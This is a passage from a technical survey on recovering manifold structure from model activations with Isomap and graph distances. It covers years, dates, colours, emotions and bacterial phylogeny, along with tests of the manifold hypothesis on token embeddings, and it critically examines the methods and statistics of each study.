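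They also reported that, with 1,000 points, the procedure found a good radius as long as the standard deviation of the noise was below about 12% of the gap between neighbouring layers of the roll. With 2,000 points, the limit was 20%. If noise moves each point by at most c, the largest safe radius falls by 2c, because the points at both ends of a false edge may move towards each other. They conceded that with enough noise, no radius both excludes false edges and connects the graph.

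The reply answers the criticism for the Swiss roll, where false edges produce distances that no flat sheet can match. The check is much weaker for curves. When a false edge joins the open ends of the two arms, the resulting loop has a residual variance of only about 0.04 in two dimensions, so someone following the procedure would accept the loop. Balasubramanian and Schwartz are therefore right that some knowledge of the shape is necessary, at least when it could be either a line or a loop, as with years and dates.

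### Choosing k for activations

*Study of Manifold Geometry using Multiscale Non-Negative Kernel Graphs* (2022) says that k or the radius is usually chosen ad hoc, and that the choice can severely affect estimates of intrinsic dimension. *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (2023) tried a range of values for both in pilot experiments and found that nearest neighbours gave more stable results than a fixed radius. One reason may be that almost all distances in high dimensions fall in a narrow band, as in the noise calculation.

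Modell and colleagues raise k only until the graph is connected, and Sansford and colleagues suggest this as a default. The rule avoids unnecessary edges, but the k needed to connect the graph depends on the sparsest part of the data and may already be large enough to cause short circuits at the tightest fold. For example, if neighbouring years were 0.6 apart on the folded wire, each point's nearest neighbour could be across the 0.5 gap, and every connected graph would then contain false edges.

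The rule can also choose a k that is too small. Suppose that two sentence templates produce two parallel copies of the year curve, with one unit between neighbouring years and 4.5 units between the copies. A year in the middle of the century has eight neighbours within 4 units on its own copy, so it links to the other copy only when k reaches 9. The years 1900 and 1999 have neighbours on one side only, so they link to the other copy at k = 5. The smallest k that connects the graph is therefore 5, and the graph is a ring in which the copies join only at 1900 and 1999. The two activations for 1950 are 4.5 units apart, but the graph distance between them is 102.5. At k = 9, every year links directly to the same year on the other copy, which removes the error.

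Sweeping k, as the 2002 reply recommends for the radius, would reveal this error, because the output changes completely between k = 5 and k = 9. The sweep assumes that some values of k give a correct graph and that incorrect graphs are less stable, so it would not reveal a false edge that is present in every connected graph.

### Pruning false edges

The alternative is to build a graph with extra edges and then delete the false ones. Removing the longest edges can miss some false ones, because they aren't always longer than true edges. In tests reported in *Recovering Manifold Structure Using Ollivier-Ricci Curvature* (Saidi, Hickok and Blumberg, 2024), a hand-tuned length threshold removed only 40% of the false edges from a noisy Swiss roll.

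Their own method looks at the neighbours of the two points that an edge joins. For an edge between x and y, it calculates the cheapest way to move x's other neighbours onto y's other neighbours, counting every edge as one step. If W is the average number of steps, the curvature of the edge is

κ = 1 − W.

On a well-sampled manifold, x and y share many neighbours, so W is small. If the edge between them is the only connection between two strands, every path from a neighbour of x to a neighbour of y must pass through both x and y. This takes three steps and gives κ = −2. Saidi and colleagues prove that as the noise vanishes, all false edges have a curvature of −1 or less with probability approaching 1.

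Some true edges also have low curvature, so the method has a second stage. It temporarily removes all edges with κ below a threshold (−0.2 in the experiments) and measures the distance between each edge's endpoints through the remaining graph. If that distance is more than about 13 times the neighbourhood radius, it deletes the edge. Otherwise it puts the edge back.

On ten synthetic shapes, this removed no true edges. It removed all the false edges from eight shapes, and 99% and 89% from the other two. Curvature alone removed 11% to 18% of the true edges. Isomap failed to unroll two noisy Swiss rolls, one with a hole, until Saidi and colleagues pruned the graph. *Sobolev–Ricci Curvature* (2026) also finds that edge length alone doesn't identify false edges, and reports that a different curvature measure can do so without deleting many true ones.

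These results may not carry over to activations. The ten shapes were in two or three dimensions, and the theory requires the noise to be less than a third of both the radius of curvature and the branch separation. The method also needs many points in each neighbourhood. If the graph is a simple chain with one centroid per year, the two ends of an edge share no neighbours, so every interior edge has a curvature of −2. Setting these edges aside leaves no detours, and the method deletes the entire timeline. Joining each year to two others on each side avoids this, but false edges that skip only a few years will still survive, because their detours are shorter than 13 radii.

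### Cleaning the activations first

Most researchers try to reduce the noise before building the graph. Each method assumes something about where the signal is.

If ten known directions contain the whole curve, projecting onto them reduces the extra term from 2σ² × 4096 to 2σ² × 10, and the stretch of length 1 measures 1.10 instead of 9.11. But PCA has to estimate the directions from the data, and it will keep formality if formality varies more than the year. PCA can also create short circuits. If the years form a tightly wound helix, it may discard the direction of the axis, which puts years one full turn apart on the same spot.

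**Centroids.** Averaging n activations with the same label divides the extra term by n. The same stretch measures 2.26 with 20 prompts per year and 1.10 with about 400. Averaging assumes that the activations for each year form a single cluster. If the model represents years differently in sport and in politics, the centroid lies between two curves, where there may be no activations.

Using the same prompt templates for every year removes differences in topic and style, but not variables that change with the year itself. Extending the result to ordinary text also assumes that the curve found with prompts like "It happened in 1934" is present when the model reads such text.

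Reconstructing activations from one group of sparse autoencoder (SAE) directions can remove unrelated features, even when those features have more variance. This assumes that the group contains all of the year feature and little else. An SAE direction contributes nothing until its input passes a threshold, so the reconstruction of a smooth curve may have corners or, in some designs, gaps. A gap in the reconstruction is therefore not good evidence of a gap in the activations.

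### Recovering a timeline from pure noise

Some of these steps can produce the structure that researchers later report. Suppose we have one activation for each of 100 years, and the activations are independent noise in 4,096 dimensions, with no information about the year.

- **Choosing a subspace with the labels.** A hundred random vectors in 4,096 dimensions are linearly independent, so some linear map sends them to any hundred positions we like. There is a direction along which the noise lines up perfectly by year, and a plane in which it forms a perfect circle. Isomap will recover either one.
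- **Averaging over overlapping windows.** If each point is the average of ten consecutive years, neighbouring windows share nine of their ten activations. The squared distance between windows m years apart is then proportional to m, up to ten years. Isomap puts the windows in order and spaces them almost evenly.
- **Pruning with the labels.** All the distances are nearly equal. If we delete every edge except those between consecutive years, Isomap returns an evenly spaced timeline.

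Averaging over separate years doesn't create an order by itself, because the averages of independent noise are all about equally far apart.

Searching many subspaces can turn up a correctly ordered ring by chance. Seven points can go around a ring in 360 orders, ignoring rotation and reflection, so someone who looks at 1,000 groups of SAE directions should expect about three to show the weekdays in calendar order. Twelve months have almost 20 million possible orders, so a ring of months in calendar order is much stronger evidence than a ring of weekdays.

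PCA doesn't use the labels, but researchers may still choose the number of components by looking at the result. Modell and colleagues usually had to project the activations onto fewer components before distances matched a simple metric. They doubt that the discarded components are mostly noise, because these often show clear structure, and suggest that the model represents similarity in a richer way than the metrics they tested. If so, the match depends on the chosen projection, and distances between the full activations may not match the metric.

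One good safeguard is to choose the subspace using only the odd years and then check whether the even years fall between them. Another is to assign the years to the activations at random and repeat the whole procedure, including any averaging and pruning. If a timeline still appears, the procedure created it.

Neither safeguard detects structure that comes from the choice of inputs. Modell and colleagues, for example, removed low-saturation colours before finding that the rest formed a loop ordered by hue. Greys and muted colours belong in the middle of a colour wheel, so leaving them out could turn a filled disc into a ring. To check, one would have to run Isomap again with the muted colours included.

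## Experiments that recover years, dates, colours and emotions

Modell and colleagues ran the most direct test of graph distances on language models, using years, dates and colours. They carried out Isomap's first two steps, but instead of using MDS to turn the graph distances into coordinates, they compared them with distances on a proposed scale, such as the number of days between two dates. This avoids the distortion that MDS adds to loops, but someone has to propose the scale first, so the method can't reveal a variable that nobody has thought of.

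### The order of years in GPT-2 small

The activations for years come from layer 7 of GPT-2 small. The team used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to extract the year feature, as Engels and colleagues had done, kept the tokens for 1900 to 1999, and scaled every vector to length 1. They didn't apply PCA before measuring distances, because the SAE output already lies in a few dimensions. The smallest k that connected the graph was 10.

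To test the order, they ranked the activations by graph distance from the average activation for 1900. The ranking had a Spearman correlation of over 0.99 with the true years and a Kendall correlation of 0.97. Spearman correlation is the ordinary correlation between two sets of ranks, and Kendall correlation is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

The Kendall correlation is more informative than the Spearman correlation here. If we take one point per year and randomly shuffle the years within each decade, the Spearman correlation is still about 0.99, but the Kendall correlation falls to 0.91. A Kendall correlation of 0.97 is about what we would get by shuffling the years within consecutive groups of four. So the graph reliably places a year to within a few years, but these figures don't show that it puts 1933, 1934 and 1935 in the right order.

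The procedure used the labels to select the year tokens and pick 1900 as the starting point, but not to arrange the other years. The resulting order is therefore good evidence about the SAE's version of the activations, but weaker evidence about the full activations, because the SAE removed everything else the model encodes at those tokens.

### Two tests of the spacing

Modell and colleagues tested the spacing with two plots, each with a point for every pair of activations. The first is the plot of cosine similarity against squared distance described earlier, in which the points should fall on a single curve. The team measured how closely they do so with Chatterjee's coefficient, ξ. To calculate it, one sorts the pairs by distance and adds up the sizes of the jumps in similarity rank from each pair to the next; a smaller total gives a higher ξ. The coefficient is 1 if distance determines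 similarity exactly and close to 0 if the two are unrelated. A rising or wavy curve can also give 1, so one still has to look at the plot.

The second plot shows graph distance against distance on the proposed scale, to test the theorem that the two should be proportional. The measure is the Pearson correlation, ρ.

Calendar years failed the second test. The team then tried log(2019 − year), which gave ξ = 0.84 and ρ = 0.99.

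The correlation of 0.99 is weaker evidence for the logarithmic scale than it appears. Even if the graph distances followed that scale exactly, they would have a correlation of 0.93 with plain differences in years, so the logarithmic scale and the linear scale that failed are only a few hundredths apart on this measure. Changing the starting date makes even less difference. Distances on the scale log(2040 − year) have a correlation of 0.99 with those on log(2019 − year), so the result can't single out 2019.

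Correlation is also insensitive to irregular gaps. On a curve with 100 points, one per year, the 4,950 distances between pairs are all sums of the same 99 gaps, and random differences between gaps average out over long stretches. If we draw each gap at random from an exponential distribution, about one in seven is more than twice the average and one in ten is less than a tenth of it. The distances still typically have a correlation of about 0.99 with differences in years.

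When Wurgaft and colleagues correlated distances along fitted curves with distances between outputs, they left out pairs of points on the same path between two centroids, because such pairs would inflate the correlation by construction. For the data on years, a stricter test would compare each of the 99 gaps with its predicted gap.

### Dates and colours in text embeddings

The experiments on dates and colours use a different kind of model, OpenAI's text-embedding model, which turns a whole text into a single unit vector with 3,072 entries. Outsiders can't see the model's layers, so these experiments analyse its output rather than its internal activations.

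For dates, the inputs were "1st January", "2nd January" and so on to "31st December". Modell and colleagues projected the vectors onto the first few principal components, built the graph, and compared its distances with the number of days between dates, counted the shorter way around the year. The correlation was 0.97.

Cosine similarity didn't match the circular scale for dates far apart in the year, but the graph distances did, because they depend on similarity only between neighbours.

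However, the correlation of 0.97 doesn't show that the model represents individual days. A model that represented only the month, with all the January dates at one point, all the February dates at the next, and so on evenly around a circle, would also give a correlation of 0.97 between distances around the circle and the number of days between dates. This is a serious alternative because every input contains the name of the month. Comparing only dates within the same month would confirm it or rule it out.

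For colours, the team took names and colour codes from a survey by the web comic XKCD and put each name into the prompt "The color of the object is <color>. What color is the object?" They proposed hue, the angle around the colour wheel, as the scale. They dropped very bright or weakly saturated colours, names that didn't obviously refer to a colour, such as fruits and gemstones, and some other outliers. The embeddings formed a loop in the usual order of hues, but the team describes spacing in proportion to hue as only "weakly plausible".

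The scale may be part of the problem. Hue angle is a convention from computer graphics, and equal steps in hue don't look equally different to people. Distances based on human judgements of colour would be a fairer comparison, and researchers could choose them before looking at the embeddings. Removing outliers also matters, because an outlier may be a colour that the model doesn't place on the loop rather than a mistake in the data.

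### Emotions with full Isomap

Benjamin Choi and Melanie Weber ran all three steps of Isomap in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*. They used Reddit comments from GoEmotions, which human raters had labelled with 27 emotions or as neutral. They showed the comments to two open-weights models, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, and asked each to pick the emotion from a shuffled list. Gemma picked the right label 19.4% of the time and Mistral 13.7%, compared with 3.6% for random guessing.

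Choi and Weber averaged the activations at every layer over all the prompt's tokens. They kept only the comments that the model had labelled correctly, and only the emotions with at least 100 such comments. This left 20 emotions for Gemma and 16 for Mistral.

Their analysis treats each emotion as a single point. For every pair of emotions, they trained a logistic regression on the activations to tell the two apart, and used its accuracy on held-out comments as the distance. Emotions whose activations overlap are hard to tell apart, so they end up close together. This distance measures overlap, not the length of any path between the two sets of activations.

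Classical MDS, applied to these distances before Isomap, arranged the emotions in a V, with neutral at the bottom and the positive and negative emotions along separate arms. Psychologists have found that human ratings of valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how intense it is) form a similar shape, because strongly pleasant and strongly unpleasant emotions both tend to be intense.

To test the resemblance, they rotated and rescaled each layer's MDS map to fit published human ratings, and compared the fit with 2,000 fits to shuffled labels. The match was significant at the 5% level in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32, including Mistral's last 14. Chance would produce about two such layers in each model. This is good evidence that the models group emotions in a way people would recognise. Replacing the classifiers with cosine distances between average activations gave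 a similar result.

### Trustworthiness in one dimension

Choi and Weber judged Isomap mainly by trustworthiness, which measures whether neighbours in the output were neighbours in the original data. For each point i, let Uᵢ be the set of intruders, meaning points among its k nearest in the output but not in the original data. Let rᵢ(j) be the rank of point j among the original neighbours of i, where the nearest has rank 1. With n points, trustworthiness is

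T(k) = 1 − [2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1))] Σᵢ Σ_{j ∈ Uᵢ} (rᵢ(j) − k).

Each intruder adds a penalty equal to the number of places by which it missed the list of true neighbours. With 20 emotions and k = 3, an intruder that was really the tenth nearest adds a penalty of 7 and lowers the score by 7/900, or 0.008. A perfect map scores 1, and placing the points at random gives about 0.52. (The k in this formula is the number of neighbours that the score checks, and it doesn't have to be the k that Isomap uses to build its graph.)

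With one output coordinate, Isomap's trustworthiness averaged 0.155 higher than classical MDS's in Gemma and 0.099 higher in Mistral. This improvement is substantial, since for k = 3, Gemma's gain would cover about a third of the distance between a random map and a perfect one. With two to eight coordinates, the average differences were between −0.026 and 0.024.

Choi and Weber suggest that Isomap straightens the V into a line from negative to positive emotions. Two coordinates are enough for MDS to represent the V, so straightening it brings no further benefit.

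This explanation fits the scores, but the V may come from using classifier accuracy as the distance, because accuracy can't exceed 1. For example, three emotions might lie on a straight line of valence, with neutral in the middle, and a classifier might separate neutral from each of the other two with an accuracy of 0.8. To stay on a straight line, the outer two would have to be 1.6 apart, but their distance can be at most 1. If it is 0.95, the three points form a V with neutral at its tip, without any difference in arousal.

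Choi and Weber also found a V shape in brain recordings from 123 people watching emotional videos, and suggest that models and people may organise emotions in similar ways. But they again used classifier accuracy as the distance, so the similarity between the shapes may come from the method.

Some of Isomap's gain could also come from choosing k to maximise trustworthiness, since classical MDS has no such setting. Repeating the search over k on shuffled distances would show how much improvement the search produces when the data contain no structure.

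### The spectrum and the distance ratios

Choi and Weber used the eigenvalues from classical MDS to estimate how many dimensions the emotions occupy. They calculated the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², which equals m when m eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. It was about 17 for Gemma and between 9 and 14 for Mistral. They describe the spectrum as diffuse, meaning that many dimensions share the variance. Only the first eigenvalue stood out, and only in 16 of Gemma's 42 layers. They take this as a sign of a dominant axis similar to valence.

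The participation ratio is largest when all the points are equally far apart, reaching 19 for 20 points and 15 for 16 points. Gemma's average accuracy was above 0.9 in every layer, so its distances were nearly equal. We should therefore expect a value of 17 from a classifier that separates almost every pair of emotions, even if the activations lie near a simple curve.

They also compared geodesic distances with Euclidean ones. The ratio of the two ranged from 1.00 at the tenth percentile to 1.80 at the ninetieth in Gemma, and from 0.80 to 1.42 in Mistral. They interpreted this as modest nonlinearity.

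The ratio can exceed 1 even when the points don't lie on a curve. It is 1 if two emotions share an edge, but otherwise the route between them has at least two edges. For example, two edges of 0.85 make a route of 1.7, which is 1.79 times a direct distance of 0.95. Near-equal distances will produce such ratios whatever the shape of the cloud.

Ratios below 1 are more puzzling, because a route made of straight segments can't be shorter than the straight line between its ends. They may arise because the dissimilarities aren't true distances. Suppose anger and disappointment are 0.6 apart, and annoyance is 0.2 from each. The route through annoyance is then 0.4 long, which gives a ratio of 0.67. No three points in any space have these distances, but a measure of overlap can produce them if the activations for annoyance spread widely enough to overlap those for both of the other emotions.

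Raw accuracies between 0.5 and 1 can't cause this, since any two of them add to at least 1. But Choi and Weber say they built the graph from a matrix |d′|, which they don't define. In psychology, d′ usually denotes a measure of separation with no upper limit. They also mention choosing an embedding dimension for the comparison, so the ratios may compare distances in two low-dimensional maps, where dropping coordinates can shorten either distance. On any of these readings, the ratios are poor evidence about curvature.

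### What 20 emotions can establish

Twenty points are enough to compare a map with human ratings but too few to show that the emotions lie on a curved surface. If emotions vary in two ways, 20 points cover the surface only as densely as a four-by-five grid. With k = 5, each neighbourhood contains more than a quarter of the other emotions, so the graph can hardly distinguish short distances from long ones. Each map is based on thousands of comments, which make the individual distances more precise but don't add points between the emotions.

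Choi and Weber repeated the whole analysis on LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct, a much larger, instruction-tuned model, which labelled 21.3% of comments correctly. Its MDS map had the same V shape and matched the human ratings in 34 of 80 layers, mostly later ones, and Isomap again improved trustworthiness in one dimension. The replication makes it unlikely that the pattern is specific to one model, but it can't resolve the doubts about the method, because the distances came from the same kind of classifier. Choi and Weber also tried Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-2-7B but excluded them because they labelled too few comments correctly.

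Choi and Weber conclude that the space of emotions is "almost Euclidean" and that linear methods are adequate for studying it. This is reasonable practical advice, since Isomap's advantage disappears with a second coordinate. But the experiment doesn't show that the underlying activations are nearly flat. It started by reducing each layer's activations to 190 or fewer numbers, most of them close together, which probably removed any curve within or between the clouds.

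### Distance ratios without a known variable

Zhao (2026), in *A Navigable Manifold of Hypothesized Consciousness-Spectrum States in Language Model Representations*, uses the same kind of ratio. She wrote short sentences for seven states, from "Collapse" to "Unity", drawing on contemplative traditions and psychology, and scored each sentence from −5 to 5. She then built nearest-neighbour graphs from the outputs of four sentence-embedding models. With k = 30, the average ratio of graph distance to straight-line distance was between 1.82 and 1.85 in all four models.

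Zhao takes ratios above 1 as a sign of non-Euclidean structure, but points with no structure also have high ratios. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are about equally far apart, so the ratio for any pair two edges apart is about 2. To rule out this explanation, one could shuffle each embedding dimension independently across sentences, rebuild the graph and see whether the ratio falls.

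Between 37% and 45% of the graph's edges joined sentences from the same state, and another 24% to 26% joined neighbouring states, so the embeddings reflect the categories to some extent. But Zhao presents the scale as a working hypothesis, and sentences about despair share vocabulary as well as a supposed level of consciousness, so shared vocabulary could also explain the edges. Without an independent measure of the variable, we can't test whether the graph distances recover it.

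### Evolutionary distance in a DNA model

Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, is similar to a language model but reads DNA. *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, tested whether distances between the model's activations match evolutionary distances between more than 2,400 species of bacteria. The researchers measured evolutionary distance independently of the model, along the branches of a published family tree that biologists had built from mutations in 120 genes.

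The same gene from two related species would give similar activations just because the inputs are similar. To avoid this, the team took random stretches of 4,000 DNA letters from each species, covering about 5% of its genome, and averaged the layer 24 activations over the second half of each stretch. They followed the method of Modell and colleagues, measuring edges by the angle between activations. The smallest k that connected the graph was 27.

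Graph distance increased roughly in proportion to evolutionary distance, except for the most distant pairs of species. Nearly all of those pairs included a species from the Mycoplasmatales, an unusual order of bacteria with no cell walls and very small genomes. Goodfire suggests that the graph may not capture this group well.

A family tree branches, so it isn't a manifold, and Isomap's last step couldn't lay it out without distortion. Graph distances could follow the branches if the graph included points where the lineages split, but the common ancestors of living bacteria left no genomes for the model to process, so every path has to run through living species at the tips of the tree.

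In *(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2*, two participants in a training programme describe their attempt to reproduce the result in four and a half days. They used 2,458 species and the same layer and k, and found the same trend but a much weaker one. *(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* (2026) gives these correlations with evolutionary distance:

| Measure of distance between activations | Goodfire | Reproduction |
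|---|---|---|
| Cosine distance (rank correlation) | 0.80 | 0.105 |
| Graph distance | 0.78 | 0.379 |
| Angle in a fitted 10-dimensional subspace | 0.98 | 0.504 |

The pair suspect that k = 27 gave a poor graph because their species, taken from three files of Evo 2's training data, covered the tree unevenly. But the first row of the table suggests that the graph isn't the main cause, since the correlation for cosine distance, which doesn't use a graph, also dropped from 0.80 to 0.105. The difference must come mostly from the species or from the averaged activations. They also report a caching error that silently corrupted some early runs before they fixed it.

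The last row of the table uses a linear map that Goodfire trained directly on the evolutionary distances. Its correlation was 0.98 on the training species and about 0.9 on held-out branches of the tree.

Goodfire also considers a simpler explanation for the match, which is that related bacteria have similar patterns in their DNA, such as how often the letters G and C appear. The team could predict positions in the fitted subspace from the frequencies of combinations of up to four letters, with a correlation of about 0.9. A model that represented only these frequencies would therefore show much of the same pattern. Running the graph method on the frequencies alone would show how much of the result depends on Evo 2.

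### Vision models and recurrent networks

Researchers have also used Isomap to visualize activations. *Beyond the Linear Separability Ceiling* (2025) compares two training objectives for a vision-language model, using Isomap to plot the average activation for each concept at several values of k. The structure in the plot faded as k increased with one objective, while the other placed the concepts along straight rays that remained at high k, which the paper takes as a sign of more consistent representations.

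Isomap becomes more like PCA as k increases, so rays that remain at high k are probably visible to PCA too. They support the paper's claim that the concepts are linear, but they don't show that Isomap was needed. The other structure may have faded because larger neighbourhoods cut across a real curve, or a sparse graph may have created a pattern absent from the activations. The plots include no known variable that could distinguish these explanations.

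*SeeSE3* (2026) studies the features that vision models compute from pictures of a fixed scene as a camera moves. The camera's position and rotation determine each image, so there are six known latent dimensions, three for position and three for rotation. The study checks whether nearest neighbours among the features are also nearest neighbours among the camera poses, but it doesn't compute graph distances. It also checks whether a single linear map converts a change in features into a change in pose.

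The first check would be worth running before Isomap, because an edge between pictures from distant poses is a short circuit. Testing the distances themselves would also require choosing how many degrees of rotation equal one metre of movement, since there is no natural conversion between the two.

Autoencoders offer a way to measure distance without a graph. An autoencoder compresses an input into a short code, and its decoder turns the code back into an image. *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations* (2025) divides the straight line between two codes into small steps, decodes each step, and adds up the changes in the output. On 100 images from each of two standard collections, eight steps gave distances that had a rank correlation of over 0.99 with those from a full search for the shortest path. This method has no neighbourhood size to choose and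 no false edges, but it needs a decoder, and it measures change in the output rather than in the activations.

Recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and carry their state forward, would be a good place to test Isomap itself. In *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions*, Fadanni, Pacelli and colleagues (2026) trained networks of 256 units on 20 tasks from neuroscience, such as responding in the direction shown or in the opposite one. They estimated the number of dimensions the activity occupies and found that it was consistently low, depended on the task and changed little when they retrained the networks.

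They didn't compare distances along the manifold with differences in angle, but their setup would suit that test unusually well. The latent variable is a continuous angle, so researchers could generate as many points between two directions as they needed, whereas the twentieth century provides only a hundred years to sample. The noise is also adjustable, so researchers could lower it to see whether the graph distances converge to the differences in angle.

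## Tests of whether model representations form a manifold at all

Isomap returns coordinates for almost any set of points, so a tidy plot isn't evidence that the activations lie on a manifold. The assumption is also hard to test directly, because some smooth curve passes through any finite set of points, including the seven weekday centroids.

### Why the hypothesis needs bounds

It might seem that the distances between points would rule some shapes out. Liu, Li and Li (2026), in *Almost-Isometric Embeddings of Graphs into Riemannian Manifolds*, prove that on their own they don't. Take any n points with any distances between them that obey the triangle inequality. For every ε > 0, some smooth closed surface in three-dimensional space contains n points whose geodesic distances are between 1 and 1 + ε times the given ones. The proof builds the surface:

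1. Place the points on the curve (t, t², t³). No four points of this curve lie in one plane, so the straight segments between them never cross.
2. Shrink the drawing, then add wiggles to each segment until it is slightly longer than the distance it represents.
3. Thicken the segments into thin tubes and keep only the outer skin.

Any table of finite graph distances can be matched almost exactly by shortest paths on some surface, even if the activations are pure noise. The surface joins each pair of points with a thin tube as long as the graph distance between them. A path along the outside of a thin tube is about as long as the tube, so the shortest paths have almost the right lengths. For n points, the surface has (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 handles, while a torus has one. For 100 centroids, one per year, that is 4,851 handles.

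Some sets of distances don't exactly fit any smooth surface. Suppose three points are each one unit from a centre and two units from one another. A shortest path between any two of them runs through the centre, and a shortest path on a smooth surface can't turn a corner. Each pair of directions from the centre to the points would therefore have to be opposite, which is impossible with three directions. This exception doesn't provide a practical test, because measured distances always contain some error.

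The tubes are very thin, so the surface has a tiny reach. Ruling out such surfaces makes it possible for the hypothesis to be false. *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan, 2013) considers only manifolds of dimension d with volume at most V and reach at least τ. Its algorithm concludes either that a manifold that meets slightly looser bounds lies close to the data, or that no manifold that meets slightly stricter bounds does. The number of samples needed to fit a manifold doesn't depend on the number of surrounding dimensions, which is encouraging for activations with thousands of coordinates. *Sample Complexity of Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (Narayanan and Mitter, 2010) had already shown this for manifolds of bounded dimension, volume and curvature. But the 2013 paper doesn't give values for some key constants, so nobody can run its test on real data.

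### Counting points in a growing ball

A more practical test counts the points within a distance r of a chosen point. On a manifold of dimension d, the volume within a small radius grows as r^d. If the data points are evenly spread, their number N(r) does too, so

log N(r) ≈ d log r + constant,

and the slope of a log-log plot estimates the dimension.

Suppose a wire passes through the centre of a solid ball of radius 10. If the wire has 25 points per unit of length and the ball has about 12 per unit of volume, the number of points within distance r of the centre is 50r + 50r³. The slope of the log of this count against log r is (1 + 3r²)/(1 + r²).

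| Radius | Points within it | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 1.02 |
| 0.3 | 16 | 1.17 |
| 1 | 100 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 1,500 | 2.80 |
| 10 | 50,500 | 2.98 |

The set looks one-dimensional close to the centre and three-dimensional further out. A connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere, so the wire and ball together don't form a manifold.

Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, turn this into a statistical test with two rules:

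- Any significant change of slope rejects a manifold.
- An increase in slope also rejects a fibre bundle.

A fibre bundle is a more general model in which each point of one manifold, the base, has a copy of a second space, the fibre, attached to it. A long, thin strip is a simple case, with a line as its base and short segments across it as fibres. Around a point in the middle of the strip, the number of points within radius r grows as r² until the ball reaches the edges and roughly as r after that, so the slope of log count against log radius falls from 2 to about 1. Noise can also make the slope fall. If it spreads activations by a similar amount in the same number of directions everywhere, the slope is high at small radii and falls to the dimension of the underlying curve. We should therefore expect a falling slope from noisy activations near a well-behaved curve, but a rising slope needs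 another explanation.

A change of dimension is not the only possible explanation. The counts in the table would be the same if every point lay on one straight line, with a density of 25(1 + 3t²) at distance t from the centre. The theorem behind the test allows for uneven density, but only in the limit of small radii. A long wire wound into a ball is a smooth curve, but it would also have a slope of about 1 at radii smaller than the gaps between strands and about 3 at larger radii.

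Robinson and his co-authors address the ball-of-wool problem by applying the rules only at radii below the reach, which they estimated by inspecting the plots for a random sample of tokens. They note that if the true reach is smaller than their estimate, any manifold that fits the data must bend sharply. A rejection therefore means that the points don't form a manifold, that the manifold bends or nearly touches itself within the radii tested, or that the density changes quickly.

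### Token embeddings in four language models

Robinson and colleagues ran the test on every token in the vocabularies of GPT-2, Mistral 7B, the mathematics model Llemma 7B and the research model Pythia 6.9B. They rejected the manifold hypothesis at a token if the p-value was below 0.001. The first, second and fourth columns of numbers below are theirs. The third is 0.001 times the vocabulary size, and the last is the number of listed p-values below a threshold of 0.05 divided by the vocabulary size.

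| Model | Vocabulary | Manifold rejections | Expected by chance | Fibre-bundle rejections | Manifold rejections at the stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 50 | 19 | 2 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 32 | 1 | 3 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 32 | 3 | 1 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 50 | 0 | 1 |

The number of rejections is close to what chance would produce. If the hypothesis were true, about 50 of 50,257 independent tests would have p-values below 0.001. GPT-2's total of 68 is modestly higher, and chance would produce a total at least that high about 1% of the time. The totals for the other three models are unremarkable.

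The caption to the paper's results says the p-values account for multiple testing, but the paper doesn't name a correction. The p-values listed for individual tokens run up to 0.00099, which suggests that the team compared uncorrected values with 0.001. If the team had already corrected them, every rejection would stand, but it would be an odd coincidence that the number of rejections in each vocabulary is so close to a thousandth of its size.

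The stricter threshold in the last column uses the Bonferroni correction, which limits the chance of any false alarm per model to 5%. Seven tokens pass it, including "Xan" and "chemist" in GPT-2, "clojure" in Llemma, "CV" in Mistral and "psychotic" in Pythia. One irregular point is enough to show that a set isn't a manifold, so the paper's conclusion may still hold. But it then depends on seven tokens instead of 195, and on the accuracy of p-values below two in a million.

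The patterns among the rejected tokens are also weaker than the paper suggests. It describes GPT-2's rejected tokens as ones that can only begin a word, but only about two thirds of the 68 it lists are marked that way. It describes Pythia's as nearly all word fragments or meaningless strings, but the list includes "Hebrew", "reasonable", "Austria" and "chairman". For Llemma and Mistral, it reports a mixture of word beginnings and fragments. We can't tell whether any of these types is unusually common among the rejected tokens without knowing its share of the whole vocabulary.

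Robinson and his co-authors suggest that irregularities occur at words with several meanings. Their examples are "affect" and "monitor", which can each be a noun or a verb, and "aunder", which becomes "launder" with one more letter. This is plausible because a token used in two ways might lie where two regions meet. But many ordinary English words have several meanings, and the team chose these examples after seeing which tokens the test rejected. A fair check would compare the number of dictionary senses for rejected tokens and for equally common tokens that passed.

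The spread of estimated dimensions is better evidence against a single manifold, because a connected manifold has the same dimension at every point. At smaller radii, the middle half of the estimates runs from 20 to 531 for GPT-2 and from 9 to 220 for Mistral. At larger radii, it runs from 8 to 32 for GPT-2 and from 5 to 9 for Mistral. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain such wide ranges.

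The individual dimension estimates are less believable. GPT-2's median of 389 at smaller radii would mean that the number of tokens within the radius doubles whenever the radius grows by 0.18%. Fifty thousand tokens are too few to sample 389 dimensions densely, so the estimate mostly reflects that a token's neighbours are all at nearly the same distance. Llemma's lower quartile, median and upper quartile are all 4,096, the number of coordinates in its vectors, which looks more like a ceiling on the estimate than a measurement.

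### From the embedding table to later activations

All of these results concern the input embedding table, the list of fixed vectors that a model looks up before its first layer. The vector for "monitor" is the same in every sentence. Work on years and weekdays uses activations from later layers, where a token's vector also depends on the tokens before it. Years could therefore lie on a smooth curve in layer 7 even if the embedding table is irregular.

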